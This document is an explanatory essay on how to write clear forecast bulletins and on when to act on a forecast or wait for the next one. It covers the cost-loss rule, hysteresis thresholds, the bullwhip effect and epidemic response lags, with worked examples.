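> Our latest forecast shows that the economy is heading into recession. We have cut our forecast sharply to −0.2%, continuing the recent downward trend. Weak shop sales are to blame. The 95% interval is −2.2% to 1.8%, and we expect next week's forecast to be in this range. All forecasts may be revised.

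The word "recession" is far too strong when there is a 42% chance that the economy grew. Without last week's number, readers can't judge whether the cut was sharp. If the forecast error a week earlier had a standard deviation of 1.05 points, a sound forecast would move by half a point or more about one week in eight, so a move that size is unusual but not alarming. The word "trend" encourages readers to expect another cut. The sentence on shop sales presents a surprise in the data as the cause of the decline. The next sentence uses the interval for the official figure as a range for next week's forecast.

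The left-hand column of this table is a better bulletin, with the reason for each sentence beside it:

| Bulletin | Reason |
|---|---|
| We can't yet tell whether the economy grew or shrank in the last three months of the year. | Most readers want to know this first. Both this week's forecast and last week's are too close to zero to settle it. |
| Our forecast is now −0.2% at an annual rate, down from +0.3% last week. | With both numbers and the unit, readers can see the size of the change and that it crossed zero. |
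| We put the chance that the economy grew at about 40%, compared with 60% last week. | The probabilities show that the outlook shifted without flipping from good to bad. Calibrated probabilities also raised trust in the 2023 snow experiment. |
| The official figure comes out on 6 February, and 95% of our forecasts at this stage have been within 2 points of it. | Readers learn when the question will be settled. The range comes from the ministry's record at the same horizon. |
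| Most of the change came from shop sales in November, which fell when we had expected a small rise. | The comparison with what the ministry expected explains why the figure moved the forecast. |
| A correction to October's export figures accounts for the rest, and we have not changed our model. | The whole revision is now explained, and readers know that it didn't come from a new method. |
| In most weeks the forecast moves by up to 0.3 points, and it is as likely to rise as to fall. | This prepares readers for more changes and discourages them from extending the last one. |
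| If Friday's figures show more than about 150,000 new jobs, instead of the 100,000 we expect, we will probably forecast growth again. | Readers know what would reverse the forecast and can check it themselves. |
| We put the chance of that at one in four. | Without this, some readers would take the threshold as a prediction. |

This bulletin has no table of assumptions because the quarter is over, so no later decision can change how much the economy grew in it. A forecast for the coming year would need at least one more sentence stating what it assumes about interest rates and government spending, and how much the forecast would change if those assumptions were wrong.

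## Acting now or waiting for the next update

A firm can use the typical size of the finance ministry's revisions to calculate that next Friday's forecast has a 17% chance of being low enough to make it freeze hiring. The firm still has to decide whether to freeze hiring today or wait a week, which depends on what the delay would cost and how far the next forecast is likely to move.

### The cost–loss rule

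Suppose that protection costs C and prevents a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Protecting costs C for certain, and doing nothing costs p × L on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C/L

If a concert organiser can hire a stage cover for £10,000, and rain would otherwise ruin £100,000 worth of equipment, the organiser should hire the cover when the chance of rain is above 10%.

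Since C/L differs between users, the same forecast can justify opposite decisions. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) makes this point about Indian farmers deciding when to sow. A message that the rains probably won't start within two weeks can't serve both a farmer who can afford to sow again and one who can't, but a probability can. *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) applies the same kind of analysis to aid sent ahead of floods, droughts and cyclones.

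The rule has three weaknesses even when only one forecast is coming. It needs calibrated probabilities, and it allows only two actions and two outcomes. It also compares average costs, so someone whom the loss would bankrupt should protect at a lower probability than the rule gives. Weather researchers still use it to put an economic value on their ensemble forecasts. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) proposes a more general method that works with any set of actions and costs, and checks whether users' actual costs matched what the forecast had led them to expect.

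### When another forecast is coming

Now suppose the cover costs £10,000 today and £20,000 tomorrow, and today's forecast chance of rain is 15%. Under the rule, the organiser should hire it today, because 15% is above 10%. But the organiser could wait for tomorrow's forecast and apply the rule then, with a threshold of 20%.

| Tomorrow's forecast | Best choice tomorrow | Average cost of waiting |
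|---|---|---|
| 60% (one chance in four) or 0% | Hire at 60%, not at 0% | ¼ × £20,000 = £5,000 |
| 20% or 10% (equal chances) | Either at 20%, don't hire at 10% | ½ × £20,000 + ½ × £10,000 = £15,000 |

The organiser should wait in the top row and pay £10,000 now in the bottom row. Today's forecast is 15% in both rows, and both forecasts are sound because tomorrow's possible forecasts average 15%. The rows differ in the size of the next revision, which is typically 26 points in the top row and 5 in the bottom row. The organiser can't work out that size from the probability of rain alone, even if the probability is well calibrated.

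Waiting is better if the new forecast is worth more than the delay costs. Without a new forecast, an organiser who passed up today's price would do best to skip the cover tomorrow, at an average cost of £15,000. That is £5,000 more than hiring it today, so the delay costs £5,000. If the new forecast will be either 60% or 0%, it lowers the £15,000 to £5,000, so it is worth £10,000 and waiting is better. If it will be either 20% or 10%, it is worth nothing, because neither result would make hiring the cover tomorrow cheaper than not hiring it.

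A forecast is worth money to its user only if it can change what the user does. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts* therefore proposes testing whether a forecast helps farmers by checking whether they change their decisions, provided they understand it correctly. This takes a smaller sample than measuring harvests or incomes.

The size of the next revision affects the organiser's decision only when today's chance of rain is between 10% and 50%. At 15%, waiting costs at least £3,000 on average, because even a perfect forecast tomorrow would leave a 15% chance of paying £20,000. Above 50%, that minimum would exceed £10,000, so no forecast could make waiting worthwhile. Below 10%, waiting is always better, because doing nothing costs less than £10,000 on average. In general, the lower limit is the cost of acting today divided by the loss, and the upper limit is the cost of acting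 today divided by the cost of acting tomorrow.

### Hurricanes and hot days

Officials preparing for a hurricane must decide whether to act or wait each time the forecast changes. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr model a decision-maker who can protect a site or wait at each six-hourly update. Protection is irreversible and costs more the closer the storm is. The storm moves across a grid of one-degree squares, with probabilities taken from the tracks of past storms. The model works backwards from the last possible decision, so each choice takes into account the best choices that could follow it. The resulting rule is to prepare when the cost of protection (C) is less than the expected loss without it (p × L) minus the value of waiting.

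*A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (2006) applies a model that plans for later forecasts to Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. Planning this way cut expected costs by up to 8%, compared with applying the ordinary rule again at every update. The gain is modest, and it comes from what the paper calls conceptual examples. Someone who keeps applying the ordinary rule already benefits from most of the new information. Their mistake is to prepare too early, which causes false alarms.

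Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, derive a formula for the case of two forecasts:

average cost of waiting = a × C₁ + (1 − a) × b × L

Here C₁ is the cost of taking protective action tomorrow, a is the chance that tomorrow's forecast will be above the threshold C₁/L, and b is the chance of bad weather if it is not. When forecast errors follow a normal curve, today's forecast and the typical errors of the two forecasts determine a and b.

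Jewson and colleagues tested the formula on temperature forecasts for Stockholm, made 108 and 36 hours ahead, for 2,760 summer days from 1989 to 2018. They counted temperatures in the top 30% as bad weather, as if heat would force an event to be cancelled. They compared the formula with always deciding on the early forecast, always waiting for the late one, and applying the ordinary rule to the early forecast and then the late one. The formula gave the best results for most combinations of costs, but applying the ordinary rule twice sometimes beat it when late cancellation cost 50% or 60% of the loss. None of the alternatives beat the formula in 10,000 simulated cases that met all its assumptions, so they think most of the difference is noise.

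The Stockholm errors also show that a new forecast may add little. Their standard deviation was 4.21 degrees 108 hours ahead and 3.79 degrees 36 hours ahead, so the typical revision over those three days was only about 1.8 degrees. With the concert organiser's costs and a 15% chance of heat at 108 hours, a is about 26% and b about 10%. Waiting would cost about £12,400 on average, so the organiser should pay the £10,000 at once.

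This calculation requires the forecast errors at both horizons, or the typical size of the revision between them. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2022) want forecasters to publish such figures. Richardson and colleagues provide typical shifts in forecast hurricane tracks for the same purpose.

### The cost of changing a plan

So far the decision maker has acted only once. Many plans can be changed later at a price, so a forecast that keeps changing can cost users money even if each version is sound. Smith (2015), a statistician at the London School of Economics, describes users who follow every change in a single forecast and repeatedly sell low and buy high. In 2011, Justin McLay, a meteorologist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, ran sequences of probability forecasts through a simple model of repeated decisions and found that the volatile sequences were consistently expensive. Those sequences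 may have come from weather that is hard to forecast, so the result doesn't prove that steadier forecasts would have been cheaper. Users should still account for the cost of changing their plans.

Suppose an extra hospital ward costs £20,000 a week to run, and a surge of patients costs £100,000 if the ward is closed. If opening and closing the ward were free, the manager should open it whenever the chance of a surge that week is above 20%. But each opening or closing costs £30,000. The forecasts for six weeks, each made at the start of the week, are 22%, 18%, 26%, 15%, 24% and 19%.

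A manager who follows the 20% threshold changes the plan six times, which costs £180,000. These changes reduce the average cost of running the ward and of surges by only £12,000, from £124,000 to £112,000.

The remedy is to set separate thresholds for starting and stopping. If the manager expects the chance of a surge to stay near its present level for about three weeks, a change is worthwhile only if it saves more than £30,000 in that time, or £10,000 a week. The manager should then open the ward above 30%, close it below 10%, and leave it as it is in between. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1989 that a firm that has to pay to enter or leave a market should likewise enter at a higher price than the one at which it leaves.

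The gap between the thresholds should be wider if changes cost more, and narrower if the forecast tends to stay where it is. The rule fails when the forecast stays between the thresholds for too long. If the chance of a surge stays at 28% for months, the ward never opens, and the hospital loses £8,000 a week on average. After four weeks, the total loss exceeds the cost of opening the ward. A manager with fixed thresholds should therefore recalculate them when a forecast has stayed between them for longer than expected.

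### Review dates and reversible steps

A simpler rule is to change plans only on fixed dates, such as the first Monday of the month. This limits the number of changes and lets staff and suppliers know when to expect them. But planners can't act on news that arrives just after a review until the next one, so the rule works best when little can happen between reviews. They usually need an exception for large changes, and the exception must have a threshold, or every revision will be a reason for a special meeting.

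Someone who can't tell whether to wait may be able to pay to keep the choice open. Suppose the concert organiser can pay a small fee today to reserve the cover at £10,000 until tomorrow. If tomorrow's forecast will be either 60% or 0%, the reservation halves the average cost of waiting from £5,000 to £2,500, so it is worth paying up to £2,500 for. If the forecast will be either 20% or 10%, the reservation is worth nothing, because the organiser should buy the cover today anyway.

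The organiser may also be able to cover half the stage for half the price, protecting half the equipment. The average total cost is then £7,500 when the next forecast will be either 60% or 0%, and £12,500 when it will be either 20% or 10%. Both figures are halfway between the costs of acting and waiting, so half a cover is never the cheapest choice. It only limits the loss from a wrong choice when the organiser doesn't know how much the forecast will move. A partial step is more useful when the first part provides most of the protection, as when a few sandbags block the lowest door.

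Making later action faster can also help. Kim and Bickel (2007) point out that investing in faster evacuation lets officials wait longer and act on better hurricane forecasts. Regnier and Feldmeier (2022), in *D Minus Months*, describe how the Allies spent months preparing so that they could delay the final decision to invade Normandy as long as possible. This allowed Eisenhower to postpone the landings by a day in June 1944 because of a storm, then go ahead on a forecast of a short break in the weather.

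Distant forecasts also matter less when plans are easy to adjust. According to the American Economic Association's summary of research co-written by the economist Antony Millner, policymakers adapting to climate change may sometimes gain more from better short-term predictions than from longer-term ones. Millner advises thinking about what you are likely to know later, when you can still adjust. This advice doesn't help much with a sea wall, which can take years to build and is hard to change.

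### How small revisions become large orders

In supply chains, ordering rules can magnify changes in a forecast. Suppose a shop sells 100 units every week. Deliveries take time, so it aims to have five weeks of forecast sales in stock or on order. Each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any change in that target.

| Week | Forecast of weekly sales | Stock target | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
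| 1 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 550 | 150 |
| 3 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 500 | 100 |

A 10% rise in the forecast, followed by its reversal, raised the order by half and then cut it to half its normal size, although customers bought the same amount every week. The supplier sees only the orders. If it follows the same rule and treats the order of 150 as its new forecast, its target rises by 250, and it orders 400 units from the factory. A week later it receives an order for 50 and orders nothing. Economists call this growth in order swings the bullwhip effect.

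Batch sizes can have a similar effect. If a factory has 480 parts in stock and buys them in batches of 500, a 4% revision in the number it expects to use, from 470 to 490, changes its order from nothing to 500.

The rules for the hospital ward also work here. The shop could ignore forecast changes smaller than, say, 15%, or fix its orders for the next few weeks. It could also close only a fifth of the gap to its target each week, which would make the week 2 order 110 instead of 150.

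These rules fail when demand really has jumped. If the shop closes a fifth of the remaining gap each week, it has closed only about half after three weeks and may run out of stock. If the product has a short season, the season may end before orders catch up, so spare stock at the start is better protection than a slow response.

### When the threat grows while you wait

These rules all save money by delaying or skipping a response, so they are dangerous when delay does damage. In the example of the concert organiser whose next forecast will be 60% or 0%, suppose that protection bought tomorrow would come too late to prevent £40,000 of the £100,000 loss. Waiting would then cost the £5,000 calculated earlier plus 15% of £40,000, a total of £11,000, which is more than acting today would cost. Acting today becomes the better choice once a day's delay makes about a third of the loss unavoidable.

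An epidemic that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week. A health department that reviews its measures every Monday could therefore face five times as many infections as if it had acted just after the previous review. Waiting for the forecast to settle is worse still. Early in an epidemic, when delay does the most harm, another week of data may barely improve the forecast of the final total, as the fitted curves of March 2020 showed.

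Start and stop thresholds can still work in an epidemic, but they have to allow for the lag in the data. If patients reach intensive care two weeks after infection and infections double every three days, then by the day the number of patients crosses the threshold, daily new infections are about 25 times as high as when those patients caught the virus. The threshold for starting must therefore be far below the number of patients the hospital can treat.

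The Imperial College report of March 2020 simulated a rule of this kind for Great Britain. In one version, distancing and school closures began when new intensive care cases reached 100 in a week and stopped when they fell below 50. The measures were in force about two-thirds of the time. Lower thresholds for stopping reduced deaths but kept the measures in place for longer.
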